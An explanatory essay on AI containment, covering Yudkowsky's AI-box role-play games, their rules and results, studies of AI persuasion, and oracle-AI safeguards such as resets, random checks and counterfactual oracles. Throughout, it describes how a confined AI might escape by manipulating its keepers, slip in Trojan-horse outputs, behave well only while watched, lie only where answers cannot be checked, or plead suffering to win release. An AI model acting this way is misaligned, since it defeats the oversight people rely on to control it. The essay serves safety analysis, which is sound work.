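# Keeping a dangerous AI in a box: the proposal and Yudkowsky's AI-box experiment

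## The proposal to box an AI, and the game designed to test it

AI boxing, or containment, means isolating an AI system from the world except for a channel that people control, such as a text terminal. The box is whatever isolates the system. People usually propose boxing for a superintelligence, an AI far better than any human at reaching its goals, including by persuasion. In *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on the AI Alignment Forum, Bloom and Multicore divide the problem into whether the builders can stop the AI from acting on the world and whether they can stop it from convincing them to let it out.

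The dispute goes back at least to the early 1990s. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, had argued that people could confine superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers and safely use what the machines produced. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, replied that confinement was inherently impractical. Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, asked readers to imagine being locked in a house with only a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly, so that a year in the house lasts about half a minute outside. Vinge thought that, given some years of their own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. Nine years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tried to test part of the question by playing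 the confined AI himself.

### What the proposal assumes

The strongest argument for boxing an AI is that a program can do harm only when its output reaches a network, a machine or a person who acts on it. The proposal is therefore to run the program on sealed hardware, with no network connection or machinery to control, and let it communicate only through a text screen. The person who talks to it, called the Gatekeeper, has the power to release it but knows what is on the other side of the screen and can refuse every request. The AI cannot release itself just by writing text. If the plan works at all, it works whatever the AI's goals are, so the builders don't first have to solve the problem of giving a machine good goals.

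In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*, a summary of their report for the think tank RAND, the security engineers Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligence must work within the limits of computation, information theory and physics. For example, an AI that intercepts a message encrypted with a one-time pad (a truly random key, as long as the message and used only once) cannot recover the message from the ciphertext alone, however intelligent it is. This shows that some barriers hold against any level of intelligence, though not that a whole box would. Vermeer and Heitzenrater also think that an AI's success in persuading people is "not assured", that an attempt risks detection, and that requiring several people to authorise a release would make persuasion harder still. A 2025 post on the forum LessWrong,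 *Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy?*, proposes training the keepers to resist persuasion, rotating them in shifts, and letting the AI talk only to people who cannot release it.

Someone who makes this case may be claiming either of two things. The modest claim is that a box helps, because it might delay a dangerous AI or expose what it is trying to do. The LessWrong post relies on this claim when it argues that even partial containment gains time. Bloom and Multicore doubt that a box would hold for long but allow that one may add some safety. To reject the modest claim, a critic would have to show that boxes are useless or that their drawbacks outweigh their benefits.

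The ambitious claim is that isolation alone makes a dangerous AI safe to have, whatever its goals. It is true only if four assumptions all hold.

- The barrier holds. The AI finds no way out through hardware, software or some physical effect that its builders overlooked.
- The Gatekeeper does not wrongly release the AI.
- The AI's output is both safe and useful.
- Whoever has such an AI keeps it boxed.

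Critics have attacked all four. On the output, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares give their current answer in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that an AI whose computers are buried in a dozen metres of concrete is safe but useless. If it may instead talk to one person, Alice, who is to build the new technology it invents, she will have to take many steps that she doesn't fully understand. The AI can then act through her without being released. The Oracle AI, a system that acts on the world only by answering questions, has the same problem. On whether owners would keep an AI boxed at all, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that developers already connect their systems to the internet because connected systems earn more. Vinge had earlier predicted a similar pressure against rules built into a machine's mind.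 He argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make the machine less able, and that competition would favour the less restricted versions.

The AI's remaining way out is through the Gatekeeper. Security people call it social engineering when someone gets past a system's defences by manipulating the people who run it, and human con artists regularly succeed at this. The proposal's defenders were confident that such manipulation would fail against someone who had been warned.

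### The argument that led to the game

This confidence was common on two mailing lists where people discussed the far future of technology. The Extropy Institute started the Extropians list in the 1990s, and *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list* names Drexler, Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Hal Finney among its notable members. Yudkowsky split off his own list, SL4 (short for "Shock Level 4"), for ideas too strange for most audiences. Yudkowsky (2000) explained to the Extropians that a shock level measures what a person can take in stride, not just what they have heard of. In *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, an early member recalls that the big topic on SL4 was advanced AI, particularly whether it would be safe or dangerous by default.

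In *AI-Box Experiments*, a message to the Extropians on 6 July 2002, Yudkowsky presented a conversation and asked whether it sounded familiar. Person1 proposes sealed hardware with a single channel to the original programmers, so that the AI can't get out "until we were convinced it was safe". Person2 says this might work for an AI less intelligent than a human, but a "transhuman AI" (Yudkowsky's term at the time for a superintelligence) would talk its way out of any box, however good, because "Humans are not secure." Person1 doesn't see how talk alone could make anyone release it if they didn't want to. Person2 replies, "It would make you want to let it out." Person1 says there is no chance of that, because one can always say no, and can't imagine anything that even a transhuman could say to change it. Person2 then offers a bet. They will talk for at least two hours in a private chat, with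 Person2 as the AI, and if Person1 hasn't released it, Person2 will pay $10.

By this stage the two are quite close. Both accept that the Gatekeeper is physically able to refuse. What they dispute is whether a superintelligence could change the mind of someone who has resolved in advance not to release it, using text and nothing else. Neither has much to go on. Person1 moves between "no chance" and "I can't imagine", and a failure to think of a persuasive argument is poor evidence that none exists, especially when the AI is by assumption the better thinker. Person2 is extrapolating to a mind that nobody has met. (Current models do out-persuade skilled humans in text conversation, as *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found, but overturning a firm resolution is a taller order.)

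Person1 also changes position. At first, the plan is to keep the AI in the box until it seems safe, which requires the Gatekeeper to judge its safety. By the end, Person1 claims that the Gatekeeper can refuse to release it no matter what. A Gatekeeper who will refuse whatever the AI says is harder to persuade, but can never act on good evidence that the AI is safe. The game tests Person1's final claim by seeing whether the Gatekeeper's resolve holds.

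The game tests only whether the people guarding the AI can keep it in. When a list member, Michael Wiik, asked what such a game could prove, Yudkowsky answered in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002) that the AI could get at the people around it mentally even if it respected every digital and physical precaution. He was assuming, for the sake of argument, that the barrier itself would hold. He told another member that proposals for bigger boxes, such as a sealed laboratory, are moot if humans cannot keep the AI in. This works against the claim that a box is enough, which fails if any one of its assumptions does, but not against the claim that a box helps. Even so, *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, suggests that the game may have helped convince the early AI safety community that constraining a superintelligence was a dead end.

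### The protocol

After the first two games, Yudkowsky published a protocol for future ones. He based the restrictions on each side on a claim someone had made in the dispute. The AI player, the human who plays the boxed AI, has to live up to the claim that a transhuman could "take over a human mind" using only text on a screen. The Gatekeeper has to live up to the claim that they can't imagine how even a real transhuman could persuade them once they had made up their mind. Most of the rules make sense as attempts to hold the players to these two claims.

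The Gatekeeper must talk to the AI player for a minimum time agreed beforehand. Yudkowsky recommends at least two hours, partly because typing is slow. The Gatekeeper may not turn away to listen to classical music, since someone who doesn't read the messages hasn't resisted them. Until the minimum time is up, the Gatekeeper also may not threaten to destroy the AI's hardware as soon as it argues for its freedom. After that the Gatekeeper may leave, but the AI player may continue for as long as the Gatekeeper will listen. Yudkowsky recalled that the second game lasted around four hours. A Gatekeeper could also avoid listening by making impossible demands, so the protocol has the players pretend that such demands have been met. If the Gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player says "here's a cure" and both treat it as real. If the Gatekeeper wants a week to think, the game skips ahead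 a week.

Within the conversation, though, the Gatekeeper can resist by any means, including logic, illogic, dropping out of character and refusing without giving reasons. Person1 had said that one can always just say no, so the rules had to allow that.

The AI player has similar freedom inside the fiction and almost none outside it. Lying is allowed, and the protocol lifts the ethical constraints that usually govern persuasion, because a real Gatekeeper would have no assurance of the AI's honesty. The AI may promise the Gatekeeper "the moon and the stars on a diamond chain". But the human who plays it may not offer the other human $100, or send thugs round. Yudkowsky calls these "creative solutions" to a problem that the game isn't about: a bribe from one player to another reveals nothing about what a boxed AI could do with words. The only real money is the stake, which he calls the AI player's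 "handicap", a sum that the AI player pays if the Gatekeeper holds out. It was $10 in the first game and $20 in the second, so the Gatekeeper had a small cash reason to refuse and none to give in. (The page with the recent book describes a $20 bet the other way round, with the Gatekeeper's $20 against nothing from Yudkowsky. The 2002 account is the one from the time.)

The AI player wins only if the Gatekeeper releases the AI voluntarily. Tricking the Gatekeeper into typing "You are out" in reply to some other question does not count. Neither does a Trojan-horse gift, which looks harmless but would free the AI, such as a blueprint for a nanomanufacturing device or a supposedly input-only internet connection that can still send requests to websites. A real AI could escape through either one, so excluding them makes the AI player's task harder than a real AI's. It also means the game does not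 test whether an AI's output is safe to use. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the list, had joked that his role-playing group would be too easy to beat, having just accepted a dubious posthuman's proposal. Yudkowsky answered that ordinary role-play probably should allow such exits, because both sides in role-play ought to have a fair chance. His game was meant to answer a question, and finding that the AI player had no chance would also have been an answer.

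There is one Gatekeeper, who has the power and the recognised right to release the AI. Yudkowsky admits that with lax security a real AI might escape by persuading a night janitor who has a mobile phone, but the game tests a boast made by people who pictured themselves in charge. The Gatekeeper may ask the AI to rebut advice from imaginary friends, but may not consult real ones or insist on a committee. Sandberg had suggested a committee and an audience, and Yudkowsky lists several committee versions as variants for anyone with the time to run them. The ban on consulting others is probably the biggest difference between the game and a serious containment plan, because it removes the safeguard that Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend against persuasion.

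A related rule lets the AI player decide the result of any test of the AI. The Gatekeeper cannot announce that the cancer cure killed the patients, or that the source code shows hostile intent. Yudkowsky's reason is that a sufficiently advanced AI could rewrite its own code and manipulate how its thoughts appear. Inspection may be more useful in practice than this rule assumes. The Gatekeeper can still disregard the results, and can tell the AI player that none of them will make a difference.

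Wiik worried that the AI player might cheat, and that agreeing to the protocol might itself be the first lie. To guard against this, the Gatekeeper has the final say on what the rules mean, and the AI player wins only if the Gatekeeper sends the public message admitting the release. If the AI player talks the Gatekeeper into waiving a rule, the Gatekeeper has consented, which Yudkowsky told Wiik "shows something in itself."

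The best-known rule is that neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless both consent. This spares them embarrassment over using a trick or being obstinate, but Yudkowsky told the mailing list that if people could read the transcript, they would say "I wouldn't have been convinced by that" and go on believing themselves immune. He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password". Secrecy is a reasonable way to unsettle confident people, but it also prevents anyone outside a game from checking whether the players kept to the other rules or what influenced the Gatekeeper.

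### How much the design can carry

Yudkowsky played the first two games before the protocol existed, against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and David McFadzean in July, and was released in both. The players had agreed only on secrecy and a two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky states that he voluntarily kept to the AI player's restrictions in both games, and he wishes he had specified the Gatekeeper's side earlier. For the two games that made the experiment famous, the evidence that he offered no real-world bribes is therefore his word and the absence of any complaint from his opponents. His policy was to play only people who advocated a box for transhuman AI and said they could not imagine being persuaded to release one. That suits a game meant to refute their claim, but it gives no estimate of how often people in general would give in. The protocol page says that, despite the word "experiment", the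 results are "strictly anecdotal evidence".

In a reply to the list on 8 July, Finney (2002) wrote that he would never have believed that people with a seemingly firm commitment could change their minds in two hours, and that a superintelligence should be far more persuasive than Yudkowsky. But he saw another gap in the evidence, since the Gatekeepers' commitment rested only on their own word. He wanted to know why they wanted the AI kept in, and what they imagined would happen if they let it out. He proposed that before each game third parties question the Gatekeeper in public, suggest reasons for keeping the box shut, and publish the transcript. Readers could then judge the Gatekeeper's resolve while the game itself stayed secret. Yudkowsky called it a very interesting point, promised to suggest it the next time he set up a game, and added the proposal to the protocol page.

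## Who won the games, and what the results are evidence for

Yudkowsky played the AI in five games. He won the first three and lost the last two.

| Gatekeeper | Date | Stake | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nathan Russell | March 2002 | $10 | Released the AI |
| David McFadzean | July 2002 | $20 | Released the AI after about four hours |
| Carl Shulman | Later | Thousands of dollars | Released the AI |
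| Russell Wallace | Later | Thousands of dollars | Kept the AI in |
| D. Alex | Later | Thousands of dollars | Kept the AI in |

In the last three games, the Gatekeeper's money was at stake instead of Yudkowsky's. People had begun offering him thousands of dollars if he could get them to release him, and he accepted after checking that they could afford to lose it. He also relaxed his policy about whom to play, since they struck him as curious rather than sincerely convinced that no AI could persuade them. He stopped after the second loss because he disliked what losing did to him. Stuart Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in a 2012 paper that he "often" succeeded, which is fair for three wins in five games, though only one win came at high stakes.

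### Other people's games

Other players have had mixed results too. In October 2008 the blogger Ron Garret played the AI for two hours and failed to get out, as he describes in *Reflections on being an AI in a box* (2008). He still came away convinced that a transhuman AI would easily get out, and that he would eventually win if he tried again.

Tuxedage, a LessWrong user, played the AI six times in 2013 and won three. Tuxedage (2013) reports the first win, against another user, SoundLogic, in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*. The other win in the title was as Gatekeeper. The game against SoundLogic used Tuxedage's own rules, which forbade the Gatekeeper to answer every message with a bare "k" or to browse other sites during the game. When a reader asked whether SoundLogic stood by the decision to release the AI, SoundLogic said no, after "a fair bit of thought",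 but added that it hadn't been a momentary lapse, because the willingness to release the AI had lasted quite a while.

Later that September Tuxedage lost twice. Each Gatekeeper paid $300 to play and would have owed another $750 for releasing the AI. Alexei held out for two and a half hours, under a changed rule that let the Gatekeeper decide the facts of the imagined world. An anonymous player held out for five hours. Before the games, Alexei gave Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning and the anonymous player gave him less than 1%. Tuxedage gave himself a 90% chance against Alexei, before the rule change, and 85% against the anonymous player. If his figures had been right, he would have lost both games only 1.5% of the time. Both winners said they had come close to giving in, and afterwards they gave him an 80% and a 90% chance against an average person. Players on both sides seem to be poor forecasters,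 and their impressions after a game don't match who won it.

In early 2024, Datawitch played the Gatekeeper against a housemate, Ra, and lost. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (Datawitch, 2024) reports that they played by text from separate rooms for about four hours, with no money at stake. Datawitch had thought that only a superintelligence could win, and had planned to keep refusing even if that meant conceding arguments. Asked about a rematch, Datawitch expected to give in again, and sooner.

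A Gatekeeper can also win by the rules and still lose control of the AI. In another game on LessWrong, the Gatekeeper delayed for two hours and twenty minutes by citing regulations and absent colleagues, and never released the AI. But by the end, the AI had access to the medical databases of 500 hospitals and live video from people's phones, and nanobots it had designed were in the atmosphere. The Gatekeeper still won under the protocol, although a real AI in that position would have little need to be released.

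Another AI player reported the most one-sided series to the SL4 list in July 2002. In Byzantine Laser's thread *The AI Box Experiment*, on a forum for the role-playing game Eclipse Phase, one poster describes it as a sequel in which somebody else also succeeded. A commenter on Tuxedage's report recalled what seems to be the same series, from "extremely fallible memory". The commenter said that the Gatekeepers probably came from outside the LessWrong community, and that all of them released the AI except a fundamentalist Christian who thought AI research immoral. This recollection deserves little weight, but if it is right, people outside Yudkowsky's circle also give in.

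No language model played the AI in any of these games. At least one recreation has Anthropic's model Claude play the person who talks to the boxed AI, but that tests whether a model, rather than a human, gives in.

### What the record can establish

If Yudkowsky had the same chance of winning every game, his three wins in five would give an exact 95% confidence interval for that chance of about 15% to 95%. Even this wide interval rests on a doubtful assumption, because his opponents differed in what they believed and in what they stood to lose.

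Shulman, a researcher on risks from advanced AI, thinks motive explains the results. He says he went into his own game intending not to care about the money, because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He told Yudkowsky that winning their game had made him overconfident, and that he couldn't beat anyone with a meaningful motive outside the game, whether money or status. Tuxedage's two losses to people with $750 at risk fit this theory.

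The theory is plausible but has little data behind it. If Yudkowsky's three wins and two losses were assigned at random to his five opponents, he would win both small-stake games 30% of the time. Moving Shulman to the indifferent group makes the pattern look stronger, because both losses would then fall on the two motivated players by chance only 10% of the time. But Shulman proposed that grouping after he knew the results.

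A large cash stake may not make the game more realistic. A Gatekeeper with $5,000 to lose has a reason to refuse that a real keeper would not have, even after deciding that release would be best for the world within the story. Shulman partly concedes this, saying that a real AI would bring real dangers that discourage release but could also offer real benefits. Money makes players take the game seriously, but it also makes them less responsive to what a real keeper would have to weigh.

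Secrecy is a more basic problem. A commenter on Datawitch's report suggested that some Gatekeepers may only have pretended to give in, either for a bribe or because a reported escape would usefully alarm the public. Outright fraud is unlikely, because a player who fixed his games would probably not have gone on to lose two with thousands of dollars at stake. The evidence is better for two of Tuxedage's games, because people who had read the logs publicly confirmed that the players had followed the rules. This is a sensible compromise between secrecy and publication, although readers still have to trust someone else's judgment of how hard the Gatekeeper tried.

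*How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) gives a long account of a game. One reader reacted as Yudkowsky had predicted, replying that they would never have done what the Gatekeeper did if they had been worried about the AI. But the same reader thought the game showed "very convincingly" what would happen with a real boxed AI. Publishing therefore seems less futile than Yudkowsky feared, because readers may learn something about how vulnerable other people are even if they still believe they are immune themselves.

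The reported games are also a skewed sample. Players volunteer, and Tuxedage chose his September opponents by how much money they offered. Gatekeepers who just type "no" for two hours have little to report. Two commenters on Datawitch's report mentioned winning as Gatekeepers, and one asked whether publication bias was at work. Another offered to bet $10,000 against $1,000 that no human could get them to release the AI, and predicted that nobody would accept. An AI player with a better than one-in-eleven chance of success would profit from that bet on average. Tuxedage told readers in 2013 that AI wins were "definitely the exception". The published win rate for AI players is therefore probably too high, but nobody can work out by how much.

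### Which side the rules favour

Several of the rules favour the AI player, above all those that force the Gatekeeper to keep engaging, forbid the Gatekeeper from consulting anyone and let the AI player control test results. A real keeper who felt worn down could leave the terminal, sleep on the decision and talk to colleagues. The Gatekeeper in the game also knows that nobody will die if they make the wrong choice.

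Other features of the game favour the Gatekeeper. Datawitch notes that a Gatekeeper has to hold out for only two hours, while a real keeper might work an eight-hour shift every day. The AI player is also only human, and can escape only if the Gatekeeper agrees. Ra, however, had the unusual advantage of knowing Datawitch well. Datawitch thinks a superintelligence could learn as much from a person's old chat logs, but it would first need access to them, which a carefully designed box would prevent.

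The Gatekeeper would find the game easier if they could consult colleagues, and harder if a superintelligence replaced the human playing the AI. Nobody has data on which change would matter more.

The games are stronger evidence against Person1's boast. One genuine case in which words made a resolved person open the box is enough to refute it, however many other Gatekeepers hold out. Datawitch is a fairly good example, because she expected to win and had planned to refuse regardless of argument, though no money was at stake. But someone can accept the refutation and still think that trained keepers working under better rules would rarely give in.

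### Repeated conversations and a second Gatekeeper

Rarely may still be too often. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a Gatekeeper has a 1% chance of wrongly releasing the AI in any one conversation. If the conversations are independent, the chance of at least one release in a hundred of them is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real conversations wouldn't be independent. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) had a language model and paid human persuaders try to steer people's answers to quiz and forecasting questions. The quiz takers' earnings depended on their answers. The model was more persuasive than the humans, whether it argued for right or wrong answers, but people complied less over repeated interactions once they had seen that it was unreliable. Keepers might likewise grow more suspicious with experience,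 and the AI might learn more about them.

The total risk also depends on how susceptibility varies between people. Suppose one person in a hundred would give in at the first attempt and the rest never would. If one randomly chosen Gatekeeper holds all hundred conversations, the total risk is 1%. If a hundred different Gatekeepers hold one each, it is back to 63%. Rotating Gatekeepers in shifts may limit fatigue, but in this extreme case it would make a release far more likely.

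Requiring a second Gatekeeper's agreement greatly reduces the risk if the two fail independently. The chance that both give in during the same conversation is then 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000, and the risk over a hundred conversations falls from 63% to about 1%. But if whatever persuades the first Gatekeeper has an even chance of persuading the second, the risk is 0.5% per conversation and 39% over a hundred, so the second Gatekeeper is still worth having but most of the benefit is lost.

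Two Gatekeepers could easily share weaknesses. They may have had the same training, work for the same employer and hope for the same benefits from the AI. Datawitch thinks that the weakness Ra exploited is common, perhaps universal. A Gatekeeper who has been persuaded may also urge the other to release the AI, and the other would trust a colleague more than the machine. To benefit from a second Gatekeeper, the builders have to make the two independent. A commenter on Tuxedage's report suggested a second Gatekeeper who reads only the transcripts and has no other contact with the AI or the first Gatekeeper, along with compulsory delays and separate readers who look for lies. Everyone who reads the transcripts would still be exposed to what the AI wrote.

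Prisons give some reason to hope that an AI could be kept in a box. One observation in Byzantine Laser's thread is that many prisoners presumably argue for their release, but very few get out that way because they have to convince a system rather than one guard. A guard on the cell block may feel sympathy, but the guard at the front door has never met the prisoner. This is good evidence that organisations can be harder to persuade than the people in them, but weaker evidence about whether a prison could hold someone far cleverer than everyone who designed it.

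### Controlled studies of persuasion

Experiments on persuasion by current AI have large samples, random assignment and published methods, all of which the games lack. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In three of them, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The chats with a persuader lasted a median of 14 minutes. Elite debaters, with paid preparation and cash prizes, moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. Among people who began opposed to the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of human persuaders.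 In the fourth experiment, participants could donate part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised donations by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

Two details bear on the design of a box. The AI's lead came largely from volume. When Hackenburg and colleagues held it to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Keepers control the channel, so they could easily impose the same limit, although a superintelligence might not depend on volume as these models did. Yudkowsky typed at human speed, so he never had this advantage. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers surveyed participants again in September, five to ten months after the conversations. SoundLogic had a similar change of heart, but a keeper's regret is useful only if it comes before the AI is out. That favours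 a compulsory wait between decision and release, though the follow-up doesn't show how long the wait should be.

A second study found that the setting matters a great deal. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, those shifts correspond to 1 and 21 percentage points.

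Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an open attempt at persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, likewise finds no evidence outside the laboratory of the large effects that researchers measure inside it. But the game's rules require a Gatekeeper to hear the AI out, so the larger laboratory figure is more relevant to a box. An obvious precaution is therefore not to make anyone listen to the AI's case for its release.

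Neither study tested people who had resolved to refuse, as a Gatekeeper has. The participants had opinions about policy, which people can freely revise. They hadn't promised to refuse anything, and nobody had trained them to resist. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI, whereas a Gatekeeper knows what is on the other side and that it is trying to get out. That knowledge probably helps. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent makes it less persuasive, and *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that warning people beforehand gives them some protection. An average shift of several points on a scale is also a different outcome from a decision to open the box, since it could come from many people softening slightly without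 any of them being close to opening it.

A closer test would pay people to refuse to let the AI out and, as Finney proposed, question them beforehand about their reasons. It would use a current model as the AI and have independent readers check the logs. Years ago, a poster in Byzantine Laser's thread called for a proper, published version of the game. He thought it hadn't happened because the people best placed to run it had already convinced themselves and saw better uses for their time.

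## Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom on an AI that only answers questions

The Gatekeeper in Yudkowsky's game has to decide whether to let the AI out. A more cautious plan is to never release the AI and only ask it questions, using it as an "Oracle AI". In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined in detail whether an AI that would be dangerous if free could be safe when used this way.

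Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assumed a fairly specific design, in which the AI runs on a computer in one place, and people ask it questions one at a time and can reset it to an earlier state. It learns about the world from a large, read-only library of human knowledge. The library makes its answers useful, but the AI also learns a great deal from it about the people who will read those answers.

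Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom divided the possible safeguards into three kinds. Capability control limits what the AI can do or learn. Motivational control shapes what it wants so that it doesn't try to cause harm. Checks and balances are ways to catch bad answers.

### Limiting what the AI can do

Physical isolation means the AI can act only through its answers. This kind of barrier is valuable because it is "dumb". A missing cable works however well the AI argues, and the builders don't have to guess what the AI might think of. A clever barrier, such as a program that scans the AI's reasoning for hostile plans, works only as long as the AI can't fool it, and the AI is assumed to be cleverer than the people who wrote the program.

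Even so, isolation is less effective once governments and companies depend on the oracle's advice, because the oracle can then bring things about without leaving its computer. It is like a mafia boss in prison, who is harder to contain than a petty criminal because people outside act on his word. Isolation therefore protects people least when the oracle is most useful to them, a trade-off central to Rob Miles's later case against relying on boxes. The oracle might also talk its way out, a risk for which Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom cite Yudkowsky's games.

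Keepers can narrow the channel further by insisting on short answers. A choice among n possible answers carries at most log₂ n bits of information. For "yes", "no" and "undetermined" that is

log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits,

which is far too little for a blueprint or a speech. But the bits add up. A hundred such answers can carry up to 158 bits, enough to spell out about 33 letters. Keepers who ask thousands of questions have given away much of the protection, and they have also given up explanations, which are often the most useful part of an answer.

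Resetting the AI after each question erases its memory, which is meant to stop it from studying its keepers or carrying a plan from one conversation to the next. The keepers can also ask it the same question twice in different words and compare the answers. But the keepers remember earlier answers, which influence what they ask next, so a fresh copy of the AI may be able to infer from a question what earlier copies told them. Copies that reason alike might even follow the same plan without communicating.

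The keepers could also put the AI in a virtual world and watch how it behaves there. This lets them see how it uses simulated power before it has any real power, and the AI would find it hard to plot against the real world if it didn't know that world existed. But an AI that knows nothing about the real world can't say much about it, and each fact the keepers supply is a clue that another world exists. A superintelligence that works out it is in a simulation could behave well for as long as it thinks someone is watching, and could also look for flaws in the simulation's software.

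### Shaping what it wants, and checking what it says

All these measures assume that the AI may be looking for a way around them. Motivational control tries to stop it from wanting one. The most direct version gives the AI a motive to keep itself inside its box, but the builders then have to define "inside" and "itself" precisely enough for a superintelligence. An AI could follow the rule literally by never leaving its computer, yet still persuade someone to build a second AI elsewhere. Forbidding it to influence the outside world would also prevent it from answering questions.

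A subtler proposal makes the AI indifferent to whether anyone reads its answers, by arranging its goals so that it expects to do equally well either way. It then gains nothing by choosing words for their effect on the reader, and can concentrate on being right. Indifference is appealing because it leaves less to specify than good values do. But an indifferent AI has no reason to warn readers that an answer is dangerous. Both proposals also require the builders to give the AI an exact motive and preserve it, which is part of the problem the box was supposed to let them avoid.

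Random checking doesn't depend on the AI's motives. Suppose that 0.5% of an oracle's answers are false and the keepers check 1,000 of them, chosen at random. The chance that every one passes is

0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.7%.

A clean result would therefore be good evidence that the oracle lies less often than that, but not that it never lies. If it gives 100,000 answers and only one is a lie, checking 1,000 at random catches the lie just 1% of the time, and one lie may be all it needs. The method also works only for questions whose answers somebody can check. Keepers can check a factorization by multiplying the factors together, but they can't check a fifty-year forecast before they have to act on it. An AI that can tell these cases apart would lie only when the keepers can't check its answer in time.

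Some of this can be tested by experiment. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues propose training two kinds of chess adviser, one to help the player win and one to make the player lose by giving deceptively bad advice. The player doesn't know which kind is advising. Chess suits this experiment because the game soon shows how good the advice was. For the same reason, judging the advice is easier in chess than it would be for most questions people would want to ask a superintelligence.

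### The verdict, and a moral worry

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom called the exercise "generally discouraging". They found that physical methods are not enough and that the other methods have serious problems. But they also concluded that people should always use boxing alongside any other precautions, and that an oracle is probably safer than an AI that is free to act. Later writers tend to cite the discouraging findings. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026), for example, cites the paper for the claim that isolating a misaligned AI as an oracle offers little guarantee of safety. That is a fair reading, but it leaves out the advice to use boxing anyway. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom's conclusions rest on argument alone, since they had no superintelligence to test, and "probably safer" could mean a large difference or a small one.

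They also raised the moral problem that confining an AI may wrong it if it can suffer. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, cite the 2012 paper as one of the few AI safety discussions that have considered this problem, usually briefly. They imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, whose makers confine her, watch her and modify her goals. They hold that a system merits moral consideration if the evidence leaves a non-negligible probability that it has interests, and they would delay building such systems until people settle how to treat them. MINT's *AI Welfare*, a review of recent work, describes a similar argument by Long, Sebo and Sims, who count boxing among several standard safety tools that may conflict with an AI's welfare.

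Mistreatment could be a particular concern with an oracle, because its keepers might erase its memory after every answer or deceive it about the world it lives in. Relying on motivational control instead wouldn't avoid the problem, since altering a mind's goals may wrong it too. These concerns don't make a box less secure, but they are moral reasons against using one. The AI could also tell its Gatekeeper that it is suffering, which would be a good argument for release if true, but the Gatekeeper could hear the same argument from an AI that doesn't suffer.

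### An oracle that predicts a world without its answer

Armstrong later worked on more exact oracle designs under harsher assumptions. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) suppose that the barrier is perfect and the oracle arbitrarily intelligent. They also assume that at least one of its possible answers would lead to its release, and that it values release above everything else. An ordinary oracle would give that answer. They looked for designs in which the oracle would have no reason or no opportunity to give it.

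Their counterfactual oracle develops the earlier idea of indifference to readers. After the oracle has answered, a random process occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automatic system then waits to see what happens in the world and rewards the oracle for accuracy. The rest of the time, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. Let F be the quantity people ask about, such as a share price in three months, and o the oracle's answer. One suitable reward is

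−(F − o)² if the system hides the answer, and 0 if people read it.

Only the hidden cases affect how well the oracle does. Nobody reads o in those cases, so o can't change F, and the expected reward is

−(variance of F) − (mean of F − o)².

The oracle controls only the last term. It does best by making that term zero, which means giving its honest estimate of the average value of F in a world where nobody sees the answer. Escaping through a persuasive answer would not increase its reward, because it receives the zero before anyone could be persuaded. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches the same result by mapping what affects the oracle's reward. The actual world no longer affects that reward, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the world.

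Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the idea on a small neural network that had to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the predicted figure. For a company that would make 6 if nobody saw the prediction, the trained oracle answers 6, and once people read that, the company makes 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. An oracle rewarded for being right after publication would instead answer 10.5, because the company would then make 4.2 + 6.3 = 10.5. The network's error fell to zero in the hidden cases but not in the published ones. This shows that training with this reward produces the intended kind of prediction, but it doesn't test the design's safety, since so small a network couldn't manipulate anyone.

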